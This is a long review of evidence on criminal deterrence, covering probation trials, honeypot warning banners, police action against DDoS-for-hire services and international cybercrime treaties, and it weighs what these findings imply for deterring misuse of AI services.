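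Hawaii tried something similar with probation, the supervision of offenders who stay out of prison. Under the ordinary system, probationers could miss appointments or fail drug tests many times before a judge sent them to prison, possibly for years. The Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) programme tested people for drugs at random and jailed them for a few days soon after each violation. Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated it in a randomised trial with 493 probationers. Within a year, police had arrested 21 percent of those in HOPE and 47 percent of those on ordinary probation.

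Many other places copied Hawaii's HOPE programme. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues then reported a trial with more than 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The programme did not significantly reduce arrests, apart from drug arrests at one site. Roodman's review covers both this trial and the Hawaii one. Hawaii's success may have depended on an unusually committed judge, or on how lax ordinary probation had been there. In either case, "swift and certain" punishment is less reliable than it once seemed, even for people who report to a probation officer and whom the police can find at home.

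Boston's Operation Ceasefire tried to make the threat of punishment more vivid. Police called members of youth gangs to meetings and told them that any serious violence would expose the whole gang to every available legal penalty, including prosecution for unrelated drug dealing. Other cities adopted the approach, with mixed results. Early reports from High Point, North Carolina, described very large effects, but later evaluators found far more modest ones.

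### Caught, convicted or imprisoned

Nearly all the good evidence on certainty concerns the chance that police will catch an offender. Nagin has therefore narrowed the usual claim to say that "the certainty of apprehension" deters people. There is no comparable evidence about later stages, such as the chance of conviction after an arrest or of prison after a conviction. Mandatory prison laws make prison more certain after a conviction, but the studies of policing don't show that such laws deter crime.

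The National Institute of Justice (NIJ) reports no evidence that a higher likelihood of conviction or imprisonment adds to deterrence. This doesn't show that it adds nothing, because researchers have rarely found a way to vary the chance of conviction while holding the chance of arrest constant.

Nagin's version of the claim is also harder to apply to attribution. Police who identify a burglar in their own city usually make an arrest soon afterwards, so researchers have had little reason to treat identification and arrest as separate events. In a cross-border case, the arrest may come years after identification, or never. The finding that apprehension deters therefore gives little support to the idea that being named deters.

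### Can certainty work without severity?

In *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, Mendes and McDonald criticize much of the literature for overlooking that the certainty of arrest and conviction can't deter anyone unless something unpleasant follows. In their example, police arrest 40 percent of offenders, courts convict half of those arrested, and the average sentence is ten years, so a potential criminal can expect 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 years in prison. If any of the three numbers is zero, so is the expected punishment. They quote the sociologist Ernest van den Haag, who wrote in 1975 that "neither certainty nor severity of punishment can substitute for the other".

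Mendes and McDonald argue that many researchers missed the effect of severity of punishment because their statistical models added certainty and severity together instead of multiplying them. They surveyed 39 analyses in 33 published studies, and 28 fitted this explanation. Models that added the two almost always showed no effect of severity, while models that multiplied them usually did show an effect.

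The argument about theory is sound, but the statistics are less persuasive. One of Mendes and McDonald's models relates the crime rate to total time served divided by the number of offences. Any error in counting offences would affect both sides of the equation, so a city that recorded only half its burglaries would again seem to have deterred burglary. A better equation would not solve the problem of two-way causation either. The studies of Florida, California and Italy avoid that problem by using a sudden change in penalties or a close comparison group, and only the Italian study shows a large effect.

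Van den Haag also thought people had taken Beccaria out of context. According to *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, he argued that the classical writers stressed certainty because eighteenth-century penalties were already extremely harsh and courts applied them haphazardly.

Modern supporters of certainty can reply that penalties for serious crime are still substantial, and that their claim is about marginal changes from the present level. The practical choice is whether to spend more on police or on longer sentences. *Criminal Deterrence and Sentence Severity* (von Hirsch, Bottoms and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the research with an emphasis on the marginal effects of both certainty and severity. The trial with unpaid fines fits this reply well, since a short stay in jail was unpleasant enough to work.

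For offenders abroad, the reply is much weaker, because severity may really be close to zero. If the authorities do no more than name a fraudster in a safe haven, the only penalty is whatever harm the publicity does. Van den Haag's objection, which has little force in a debate about American prison sentences, applies directly here.

Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, think the field has paid too little attention to how certainty, severity and celerity combine. They point out that no punishment consists of certainty alone. A study of sentence length measures the effect of severity only at the levels of certainty and celerity in the place studied. They suggest that severity may have a negligible effect when certainty is low. In the newsletter *The Criminologist* (2026), they add that severity might start to matter only once certainty passes some threshold. They call the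 evidence for the classical theory mixed, and think researchers know little about when legal sanctions deter.

Mears and Stafford offer a new theory but no new estimates, so the older reviews are still the best guide to effect sizes. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) concluded from about 20 years of economic research that crime responds to police and to attractive legal work. They found far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. The finding about work may be relevant to skilled computer users in countries with few good jobs.

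### What offenders know about the risk

NIJ attributes the weak effect of severity partly to criminals knowing little about the sanctions for specific crimes. Teenagers approaching 18 may be better informed than most. In interviews that Lee and McCrary cite, a 12-year-old arrested for stealing from cars had learned from police visiting his school that adults faced harsher punishment. The Florida teenagers had all been arrested at least once and probably had some idea too, so ignorance is unlikely to fully explain their weak response.

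Nagin reports that in surveys, people who think they are likely to be caught also report less offending, or less intention to offend. Most of these surveys asked about the certainty of punishment and neglected its severity, as Mendes and McDonald note, so they can't show which matters more. The correlation may also arise because people who offend and get away with it learn that the risk is low. Tyler similarly notes that being punished changes people's estimates of how likely they are to be punished again.

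Mears and Stafford emphasise that people learn both from being punished and from escaping punishment, whether it happens to them or to others. A burglar in Minneapolis probably knows several people who have been to jail, but a fraudster in a safe haven may have worked for years among colleagues who have never had trouble with a foreign court, and would weigh one announcement from a distant prosecutor against all that experience.

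### From Florida to a safe haven

The finding on severity applies fairly easily to offenders abroad. Florida's teenagers faced a real chance of adult prison, yet tripling their expected time in custody barely changed their behavior. Adding years to a sentence that a foreign offender will almost certainly never serve should have even less effect.

Findings about the certainty of arrest are harder to apply across borders. Lee and McCrary put the chance of arrest for a serious crime in the United States at about 8 percent, because victims report about 42 percent of such crimes and police make an arrest in about 20 percent of those. American offenders usually escape arrest because nobody reports them or the police never identify them, not because the police cannot reach them. A DNA database or a better detective can help police identify more offenders, whom they can then normally arrest. None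 of the studies tested the effect of raising the chance of arrest for people whom the police could identify but not reach.

Elasticities from American cities can't be used to predict the effect of cooperation with a former safe haven, because economists estimate them from modest changes in risk, and such cooperation could raise the risk from almost none to a substantial level. Suppose it raised the chance of arrest from 2 percent to 20 percent, an increase of 900 percent. If a 1 percent increase in the chance of arrest cut crime by 0.5 percent, simple multiplication would give a fall of 450 percent, which is impossible. Treating the elasticity as a constant power (10 to the power −0.5) gives a fall of 68 percent, which is possible, but no evidence supports it.

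Offenders abroad might still react strongly to a slight rise in risk if they overestimate rare dangers. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) summarises Durlauf and Nagin's suggestion that such overestimates could explain large responses to hot-spot policing and to advertising about enforcement. But the studies of policing can't show whether a few extraditions would have a similar effect, because everyone in them lived within reach of the police.

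## Studies of warnings, arrests and takedowns against online attackers

Researchers who study online attackers usually count intrusions or attacks and look for a change after a warning, an arrest or the seizure of a website. Some attackers live beyond the reach of the police who pursue them, but researchers rarely know who the attackers are, so they can't tell how many of the people who stopped were abroad. This research therefore may not fill the gap left by studies of American cities.

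### Warning banners on decoy computers

A few researchers have tested warnings in randomised experiments. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up decoy computers and waited for intruders to break in by guessing passwords. About half of the decoys, chosen at random, then displayed a warning that someone was monitoring the system, that intruders could face criminal and civil penalties, and that the evidence might go to the police. The other decoys displayed no warning.

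Researchers recorded 1,058 incidents on 86 decoy computers that intruders broke into in one experiment, and 3,768 on 502 in another. The warning banner did not make intruders leave immediately or return less often, but intrusions were significantly shorter on the computers that displayed it.

Maimon and colleagues interpret this as restrictive deterrence, since an intruder who leaves sooner may be trying to reduce the risk of being identified. Leaving sooner also gives the intruder less time to do damage.

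Later trials were less encouraging, and CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database that evaluates crime programmes, rates warning banners "Ineffective". Theodore Wilson and colleagues recorded 2,942 incidents on 660 decoys, about half of which displayed a short surveillance notice. According to CrimeSolutions, the notice had no significant effect on whether intruders typed commands or returned. START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, summarised the same trial more favourably in 2015, as evidence of restrictive deterrence. Alexander Testa and colleagues found no overall effect of warnings on whether intruders explored the system or changed its file permissions.

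A more basic objection is that most of the intruders were probably automated scripts rather than people. Vetterl (2020), in *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things*, repeated the experiment for a year on the same university network, but had some decoys display meaningless filler text as long as the warning. Vetterl found that the warning had no deterrent effect, although it should have worked better than the filler if intruders feared punishment. Most of the sessions came from automated scripts. In another year-long experiment, intruders had to solve a puzzle that software usually fails, and the number of humans was orders of magnitude lower than earlier researchers had assumed.

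Scripts could also explain the original result. A script that has just broken into a computer checks the text it receives for signs that the machine is usable, and an unexpected message can make the script fail and end the session early. In one of the earlier experiments that Vetterl reviews, intrusions lasted an average of 15 seconds with a warning banner and 23 seconds without one. The eight-second difference could easily come from scripts that failed to parse the banner.

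The banner experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether people fear punishment. The same problem arises when someone sends an AI agent to break into a computer. Unlike a simple script, the agent can understand a warning, but the person who would go to prison may never see it.

Warnings may work better when a person reads them. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) cites an experiment by Prichard and colleagues in which some warning messages halved visits to a website offering "barely legal" pornography.

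### Counting attacks for hire

The largest body of evidence on police action online concerns booters. These are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with so much traffic that it stops working. They charge perhaps $10 to $20 a month. Many customers use them to knock opponents out of online games, and some teenagers use them to disrupt school exams. Running a booter is illegal in most countries, though operators often say they are testing whether a server can withstand heavy traffic.

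Booters suit deterrence research because researchers can count their attacks in two separate ways. Many booters bounce their traffic off third parties' poorly configured machines. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre runs decoys that resemble such machines, and it logs the target whenever an attacker tries to use one. Most booters also publish a running total of their attacks, apparently as advertising. Neither count depends on victims reporting a crime or on police recording it, so both avoid the record-keeping error that undermined early comparisons of American states.

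Both counts have weaknesses. The decoys record each attack's target but not who ordered it. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) checked the decoy data against a leaked log from Webstresser, a large booter. They found that the decoys had captured nearly all attacks of certain kinds but only about a third of the attacks they might have been expected to see. Booters can lie about their totals. One started its counter at 150,000, and the researchers excluded another because it kept reporting multiples of 1,000. They found no sign that the ten busiest booters were inventing their figures. The two counts were moderately correlated (0.47) and fell sharply at the same times.

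### Arrests, sentences and takedowns from 2016 to 2019

Collier and colleagues had five years of decoy data and modelled almost three of them, from June 2016 to April 2019. Their method, interrupted time series analysis, uses the past to predict how many attacks would have occurred without an intervention. In simplified form, the model is

ln(A) = a + b·t + s + c·D.

A is the expected number of attacks in week t, a is a constant, b is the trend, and s adjusts for the time of year, since attacks rise in school holidays. D equals 1 in the weeks when an intervention may have had an effect and 0 otherwise, so the intervention multiplies the expected number of attacks by e^c. For the police operation of December 2018, c was −0.393, and e^−0.393 is about 0.675, so there were about a third fewer attacks than the model would predict without the operation.

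Attacks fell significantly below the prediction in five periods, each of which began near a well-known event.

| Event | Attacks compared with prediction | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing in the Mirai case, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
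| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

The longest reduction lasted 13 weeks and followed a decision by a private company. HackForums, the main English-language forum where booters advertised, removed the section for these adverts and banned them after a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent. This was denial by a gatekeeper, because it made booters harder for customers to find. But about six weeks into the reduction, in early December 2016, police in several countries made 34 arrests and questioned and cautioned 101 suspects, so the forum's decision may not explain the whole reduction.

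The takedown of Webstresser, then the largest booter, had a smaller effect that took two weeks to appear. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled, which Collier and colleagues attribute to revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

In December 2018 the FBI announced three arrests and the seizure of 15 domains, the web addresses customers used to reach the booters. Seven services went offline immediately, including two of the three largest. The third ended up with about 60 percent of a smaller market. Growth resumed in March, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name.

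Collier and colleagues consider this the most effective intervention, but their own figures give some reason for doubt. The 40 percent fall that began in late October lasted eight weeks, almost exactly until the FBI acted, so attacks were already far below the model's prediction before the seizures. The model also assumes steady growth of about 1 percent a week, or roughly two-thirds a year. If growth had stalled in the autumn for some other reason, the gap between predicted and actual attacks after December would look like an effect of the seizures.

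Publicised court cases had no consistent effect. In April 2017 a British court sentenced the 19-year-old operator of a booter called Titaniumstresser to two years in custody, and no significant fall in attacks followed. A fall in attacks in December 2017 coincided with a suspended sentence. On online drug markets, Isak Ladegaard found that high-profile sentences appeared to increase sales. These results fit the finding that longer sentences do little to deter offline crime, although the number of cases is very small.

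### Police adverts

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google search adverts to tell young people in the UK who were looking for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal.

Attacks on British targets had been growing throughout 2017, though more slowly than attacks on American ones. While the adverts ran, attacks on British targets stayed flat and attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Attacks on British targets did not start growing again until August. The American figures serve as a comparison group, which makes this result more persuasive than a simple fall after an arrest. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) puts the campaign's cost at only a few thousand pounds.

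Collier and colleagues doubt that the adverts worked through classical deterrence, in which offenders weigh the risk of punishment. Many people in the booter community believed that the attacks did little harm and were effectively legal, and the adverts may have worked by correcting these beliefs. But someone who learns that an act is a crime may also start to expect punishment for it, and the attack counts are consistent with both explanations. If the adverts worked only by correcting these beliefs, they would not affect a professional criminal who already knows the law.

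Moneva and Leukfeldt tested whether the British result would hold elsewhere by examining seven advert campaigns that ran in 2021 and 2022 in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in attacks in a country that ran adverts with the change over the same period in similar countries that did not. If attacks fell by 30 percent in Portugal but by 10 percent in the comparison countries, they would attribute only the additional 20 percentage points to the adverts.

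Five of the seven campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36 percent in Portugal relative to the comparison countries, but rose by 30 percent during one of the Dutch campaigns. Moneva and Leukfeldt conclude that the campaigns are not clearly effective in the short term.

The study's estimates are too imprecise to show that the adverts had no effect. Each test compared one country with only three or four others, and even an estimated fall of 27 percent in Denmark was not statistically significant. A national campaign also reaches only some of the people who attack that country. In a leaked database from one booter, 48 percent of the attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands. In Norway, Google ended the campaign early because it thought the police had broken its advertising rules.

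Another possible reason for the different results is that the NCA was visiting young suspects at home while its adverts were running. A visit shows users that the police know their names and addresses. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the visits, or the combination of visits and adverts, may have caused the British reduction. If so, the result would be much harder to reproduce against people abroad, because the NCA can show them adverts but can't easily visit them.

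### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

In December 2022, police from the United States, Britain and the Netherlands began a much larger campaign. The FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating, and police arrested seven people. In May 2023 they seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, including nine booters they had targeted in December. Vu and colleagues, some of whom had helped the police choose targets, measured the campaign's effects.

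Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May came back, half of them within 42 hours. Operators had become quicker at getting back online after registering a new domain, taking a median of eight hours in December and two hours in May. They also seem to have moved away from American companies. Of the domains seized in December, 88 percent had been registered in the United States, compared with 69 percent in May, though the May figure rests on only 13 domains. Police had left one booter out of the December seizures because its domains and servers were outside the United States.

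The replacement sites appeared quickly, and most had nearly the same name as the originals, but they attracted 80 to 90 percent less traffic. Some customers probably couldn't find them, especially after a popular directory of booters shut down, and others may have stopped trusting them.

Attacks fell by less than traffic did, by 20 to 40 percent according to Vu and colleagues, and recovered within about six weeks. They used four sources: two networks of decoys called Hopscotch and AmpPot, alerts from the security company Netscout, and the booters' own totals. The table shows approximate weekly attacks before and after the December seizures. The last two columns show their regression coefficients, converted to percentages, for those seizures and for Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The Netscout figures cover only the type of attack most associated with booters.

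| Source | Before | After | Modelled change, December 2022 | Modelled change, Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 | 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 | 40,000 | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout | 100,000 | 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

In two of the four sources, counts fell about as much over an ordinary Christmas as they did after the seizures. Vu and colleagues still think the seizures probably had an effect, because counts in all four sources fell significantly in 2022 and Netscout's reached its lowest level then. But they accept that their estimates may include a seasonal lull as well as the effect of the seizures, and so are an upper limit.

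None of the sources shows a significant change after the May seizures. The decoy counts are too noisy to be informative here. AmpPot's estimate, for example, is compatible with anything from a 58 percent fall to a 9 percent rise. The booters' own totals are steadier and rule out a fall of more than about 9 percent. The May operation was smaller, and the operators who had returned after December were presumably the most committed.

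Since the seized booters never recovered most of their traffic, the attacks must have come from somewhere else. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the self-reported attacks, survived both rounds of seizures but did not grow unusually fast. Vu and colleagues think the recovery after December came mainly from new, smaller services. Customers had little difficulty switching, and about a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites had visited more than one.

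The best sign of deterrence is the 23 booters that did not return after December. A replacement domain is cheap, and other operators were back within a day, so losing a domain doesn't by itself explain why these 23 stayed away. Seven arrests can't account for most of them either. On Telegram, one operator called the business risky and unsustainable and linked to the FBI's announcement. Others offered their software for sale or looked for freelance programming work. But most booters earn very little, so some operators may have decided that rebuilding wasn't worth the effort.

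Police also tried to make customers suspicious of every booter. The NCA set up fake ones that showed a warning to anyone who registered. On their busiest day the fake sites received about a third as many visits as the seized and returning sites combined, but interest faded within about a week. On HackForums, where users had once mocked the British police as incompetent, Vu and colleagues found more posts about being arrested and far fewer about booting being legal. There were few such posts, though, and the forum no longer seems to supply many of the booters' customers.

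### The operation of April 2026

The international campaign against booters, Operation PowerOFF, has since put more effort into reaching customers. On 13 April 2026, police in 21 countries joined a coordinated week of action. Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026) quotes Europol, the European police agency, as reporting 53 domains taken down, four arrests, 25 search warrants and more than 75,000 warning emails and letters. The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) says the recipients were suspected users. Police also obtained databases with more than 3 million user accounts, according to The Hacker News.

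These figures measure police activity rather than changes in attacks, but they give a rough idea of how likely users were to face consequences. If every account belonged to a different person, about one user in 40 received a warning, and fewer than one in 100,000 was arrested. The real chances are probably somewhat higher because many people open several accounts, though some of those arrested may have been operators rather than customers. Either way, a customer is far more likely to receive a letter than to be prosecuted. The letter can deter only if the recipient believes that something worse will follow, or is young enough to worry about a parent opening it.

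Mass warnings could produce much better evidence than seizures have. If police sent warning letters on randomly chosen dates, researchers could compare people who had received one with people who were still waiting, and check who opened a new account or ordered another attack. A seizure affects everyone at once, so researchers can only compare behavior before and after it.

### What interrupted time series can show

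An interrupted time series can show that attacks fell below their usual level at a particular time, but it is much less reliable evidence that the police caused the fall. Collier and colleagues looked for unusual dips and then matched them to events, with about a dozen well-known arrests, sentences and takedowns to choose from in less than three years. Vu and colleagues started from known dates but tried different start and end points to see which fitted best. Both practices make a chance dip more likely to look like an effect.

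Differences between countries are some evidence that the dips in attacks after interventions weren't random. Attacks on French targets fell less than others after several interventions, which makes sense if French customers use French-language booters and don't follow English-language news. Attacks on British targets levelled off when only Britain was running adverts.

Collier and colleagues cite work by Daniel Kopp and others, who measured internet traffic directly and found that the December 2018 operation reduced attacks, though by less. But Kopp's team had only four months of data and could not adjust for seasonal changes in attacks.

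When attackers switch methods, it can look like a real reduction in attacks. From March 2019, the booters' own totals kept growing while the decoy counts stayed roughly flat. Collier and colleagues believe customers were moving to types of attack that the decoys don't detect. Judged by the decoy counts alone, the operation's effect would have seemed to last longer than it did. Studies of AI misuse would face the same problem if they used reports from a single provider.

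Even a real drop in attacks may not be due to deterrence. Seizing a website is denial and arresting its operator is incapacitation, though news of either may deter other people. In December 2018 all of this happened on the same day, so we can't tell from the attack counts how much each contributed. We also can't calculate an elasticity to compare with those for policing, because nobody measured how much the chance of punishment changed.

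The studies also provide little evidence about safe havens. Collier and colleagues found no significant fall in attacks on Russian targets after the Webstresser arrests, and suggest that Russia's approach to extradition may explain this. But their data show where the targets were, not where the attackers were. Their paper is also inconsistent about December 2018. Its estimates show a significant 33 percent fall in attacks on Russia, but its discussion reports none.

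### Booter customers and users of AI services

Booter customers are among the easiest online offenders to warn. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the researchers who studied the 2022 and 2023 seizures, describes the typical customer as young, fairly inexperienced and barely aware of how to avoid being traced. Only about 2 percent of visits to the seized sites came through public services that hide a user's IP address. The United States accounted for 37 percent of visits, and no other country accounted for more than 6 percent. Police tend to warn customers instead of prosecuting them because they believe many are children.

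Some people who misuse AI are probably similar. A teenager who pays a website to make fake nude pictures of a classmate needs no skill, may not think of it as a serious crime, and lives where the police can visit. Warnings or minor obstacles might deter such a person. When PayPal closed the accounts of the booter vDOS, only 11 percent of the customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Few casual customers seem willing to learn a new payment system to commit an offence.

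A fraud gang in a safe haven or an intelligence officer has little in common with these customers. Such professionals already know they are breaking the law and are used to hiding. A warning from an AI provider might mainly alert them that they had been noticed, and prompt them to open another account or work more carefully. The booter studies can't show how they would respond, because they make up an unknown and probably small share of the customers.

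Takedowns may also work less well against AI misuse than against booters. A booter has to keep a website and a supply of attacking machines running, and new customers have to be able to find it. An AI website built for unskilled users has similar weaknesses, so seizing it might reduce misuse for a few weeks, as the booter seizures reduced attacks. But someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the model after police take down the site it came from.

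Providers of hosted models could test warnings more rigorously than the police have. A provider can show a warning to a random half of the users who make a suspicious request, and count how many in each half try again. It would lose track of anyone who left for another service, but it would know which users had received the warning, unlike the police who bought search adverts.

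## Studies of treaties, safe havens and ransomware gangs

None of the studies of policing or booters measured what happens when a government gains more power to reach offenders abroad. Researchers can study this through treaties, because a country that joins one gets help from the other members. The first treaty on computer crime was the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention. Its members promise to outlaw acts such as hacking and computer fraud, collect electronic evidence for one another, and extradite suspects or consider prosecuting them at home.

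### How one country gets help from another

Suppose someone in country B uses a rented server in country C to break into a hospital in country A. Police in A need the server's records, which the hosting company may delete within weeks, so they ask C to have the company preserve them. The Budapest Convention requires each member to staff a contact point day and night for urgent requests, and to have the requested data preserved for at least 60 days. To see the records, A has to send C a formal request for legal assistance, and a court or prosecutor in C then orders the company to hand them over. If the records lead only to another rented server in country D, A has to repeat the process with D.

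C may refuse unless the act is also a crime under its own law, a condition that lawyers call dual criminality. Some hackers know about it. *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) reproduces a hacker forum post that explains dual criminality with the case of a man in the Philippines. The United States could not prosecute him for spreading a worm because the Philippines had no law against it at the time.

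Once investigators have a name, A asks B to arrest the suspect and hand them over. A court in B checks that the offence qualifies, which under the Budapest Convention means it carries at least a year in prison in both countries. In many countries a minister then makes the final decision. B can refuse if it considers the offence political, and many constitutions forbid extraditing citizens. If B refuses because the suspect is its citizen, the treaty requires it to submit the case to its own prosecutors if A asks.

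A safe haven can stop enforcement by leaving a request for evidence unanswered, declining to make an arrest, or opening a case at home and not pursuing it. A country that protects its citizens from extradition is not necessarily a safe haven. Brazil's constitution protects people born Brazilian from extradition, but Brazilian courts can try them for crimes committed abroad. Russia's constitution also forbids the extradition of citizens, and Russia has never joined the Budapest Convention.

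### Attacks before and after countries enforced the treaty

Hui, Kim and Wang tested whether the Budapest Convention reduced denial-of-service attacks, the kind that booters sell. They had records of attacks on computers in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. The attackers forged random return addresses, so the victims' computers sent replies to addresses all over the internet. Researchers who monitor unused addresses can count victims from the replies that arrive there, without relying on crime reports.

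According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST, 23 of the countries were in the treaty, 12 of them with reservations, meaning that they had opted out of particular clauses. In simplified form, the model is

ln(V/H) = a + d + t + c·E + controls.

V is the number of internet addresses under attack in a country on a given day, and H is the number of computers connected to the internet there. The term a accounts for lasting differences between countries, d for worldwide surges on particular days, and t for each country's own trend. E equals 1 once a country enforces the treaty and 0 before. The controls include income, unemployment, internet use, the quality of government and the number of domestic laws against computer crime. The estimate of c therefore depends on whether attacks on a country fell when it began enforcing the treaty, compared with attacks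 elsewhere on the same days.

Hui and colleagues found that enforcing the treaty reduced attacks by at least 11.8 percent. Attacks fell by as much as 68.7 percent in countries that enforced it without reservations, according to HKUST, but did not fall in countries with reservations. The reservation that mattered most concerned preserving stored data for other countries. Hui and colleagues infer that attackers consider international cooperation when choosing targets.

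The paper's appendices report several other comparisons. The table converts their coefficients to percentages.

| Comparison | Change in victims |
|---|---|
| Only the 23 enforcing countries | −16% |
| Only the 41 Council of Europe countries | −13% |
| Countries that began enforcing in 2006, against countries that never did | −44% |
| First year of enforcement, against no enforcement | −19% |
| Second year | −24% |
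| Third year | −38% |
| Fourth year | −67% |

Every estimate is negative, and the first two are close to the main one. Comparing only enforcing countries is useful because countries that join a treaty may differ from those that never do. The growth over time would make sense if it took a few years for police to learn the procedures and for attackers to notice. But only the earliest members could reach a fourth year by 2008, so the last estimate is based on a smaller and different group than the first.

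Some attacks seem to have moved to non-enforcing countries, where HKUST reports that attacks increased because of spill-over. In one appendix model, having a larger share of network connections to enforcing countries was associated with more attacks on non-enforcing countries and fewer on enforcing ones. Hui and colleagues also cite this displacement as evidence that attackers are rational.

### Problems with the treaty estimates

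Displacement complicates the policy and can also inflate the estimate of the treaty's effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that two equal groups of countries each suffer 1,000 attacks. One group joins the treaty, and 50 attacks move from it to the other. Members now suffer 950 attacks and non-members 1,050, so the treaty appears to have reduced attacks on members by about 10 percent, although the total hasn't changed. The error is smaller if the displaced attacks spread over many countries, but part of the 11.8 percent could still reflect attackers choosing different victims.

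The data also give only the victims' locations. An attacker in Romania who switched from Estonian computers to Indian ones would count as a success for Estonia. The study therefore can't show whether the treaty deterred people living in member countries, who had become easier to arrest, or whether people in safe havens changed their behaviour. It also can't show what happened to the chance of arrest.

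Governments choose when to join a treaty, and may improve their police or network security at the same time. Of the 23 enforcing countries, 20 also introduced domestic laws against computer crime during the period. The model adjusts for the number of such laws but not for how seriously countries enforced them. The study has 16,429 daily observations, but its evidence on the treaty comes from only 23 countries.

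The estimates also vary by year. Enforcement was associated with 28 percent more attacks in 2004, no significant change in 2005, and reductions of 23 percent in 2006, 22 percent in 2007 and 34 percent in 2008. A delay before enforcement took effect might explain the 2005 result, but it doesn't explain the increase in 2004.

The result about reservations is also harder to interpret than it looks. The treaty lets a member reserve the right to refuse to preserve data when dual criminality is missing, but not for the core offences that every member must outlaw. Those offences include denial-of-service attacks, which disable a computer by flooding it with traffic, so a country with this reservation should still have preserved evidence of them like any other member. Perhaps attackers didn't know the details, or governments that made reservations were less willing to cooperate in general.

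Some hackers in the forum posts thought about borders. One advised, "Never hack without knowing the laws", and another suggested routing attacks through countries that don't cooperate with the victim's police. Others thought nobody ever got caught. Most of the posts date from 2009 to 2011, after the attack data end, and none shows that a hacker changed targets because of the treaty.

Two earlier papers by some or all of the same researchers give a mixed picture. Wang and Kim (2009), in *Cyber Attacks*, counted attacks by country of origin, using records from 62 countries between 2003 and 2007. Signing the treaty was associated with 16 to 25 percent fewer attacks from the signing country. However, an attack's apparent origin may be a hijacked computer that someone controls from another country. Ratification and entry into force had no significant effect, although they create the legal duty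 to cooperate and signature does not. Wang and Kim attribute the lack of a significant effect to the smaller number of observations and the close correlation between the measures. They also cite earlier work by Ivan Png and others, who found that domestic enforcement had no significant deterrent effect, but that attacks from other countries rose substantially after enforcement in the United States.

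The other paper, *Marginal deterrence in the enforcement of law* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2013), points the opposite way. It studied denial-of-service attacks on 240 countries over five years and found that enforcing the treaty made attacks 43 to 52 percent more intense, with no significant fall in a country's chance of being a target. Hui, Kim and Wang attribute this to a failure of marginal deterrence, which means giving offenders a reason to choose a lesser crime over a greater one. If a small attack and a large one carry much the same risk, someone who has already decided to attack has no reason to choose the small one. Both papers could be right, since they measure different things, but the contrast suggests that the treaty's apparent effect depends heavily on what researchers count.

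The 2017 paper is still the most direct test of international cooperation against online offenders, and it supports a modest effect. Its data are from before ransomware gangs took payment in cryptocurrency, and long before AI misuse. The convention's membership has also grown, and the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties. Attackers who want to avoid targets in member countries now have fewer options, but they can still live in a country that is not a member.

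### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN Cybercrime Convention, a newer treaty, includes some of the governments that stayed out of the Budapest Convention. Russia first proposed it, and the UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that 96 countries had signed by 4 December 2026 but only three had ratified. The treaty takes effect only after 40 ratifications, and the United States has not signed.

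The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as signatories. Signing does not commit them to hand anyone over. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026) reports that Russia plans to send the treaty to its parliament by the end of 2026 and to ratify it with reservations, whose scope is not yet known.

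The three ratifications show how much discretion governments keep. Azerbaijan will accept the treaty as a legal basis for extradition. Vietnam will do so only with countries that do the same, and has declared that the treaty's provisions take effect only through its own law and cooperation agreements. Qatar has opted out of three articles that it considers contrary to Islamic law and its social values. A government that wants to protect a useful hacker would probably find a lawful way.

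The main human rights objection to the UN treaty is that it expands state power without adequate checks. Tech Policy Press' *Dispatch from Hanoi* reports that many critics say this, particularly about the articles on access to electronic evidence and cross-border cooperation. They prefer the Budapest Convention, which has stronger safeguards and, for its European members, oversight by the European Court of Human Rights. The UN treaty covers evidence of any crime that carries at least four years in prison, so a government that imposes such sentences on its critics could ask other countries for those critics' emails.

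A country may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that its purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. This safeguard helps only if the government receiving the request wants to use it. Two governments that both imprison dissidents could help each other without objection. Beccaria had much the same worry about extradition treaties.

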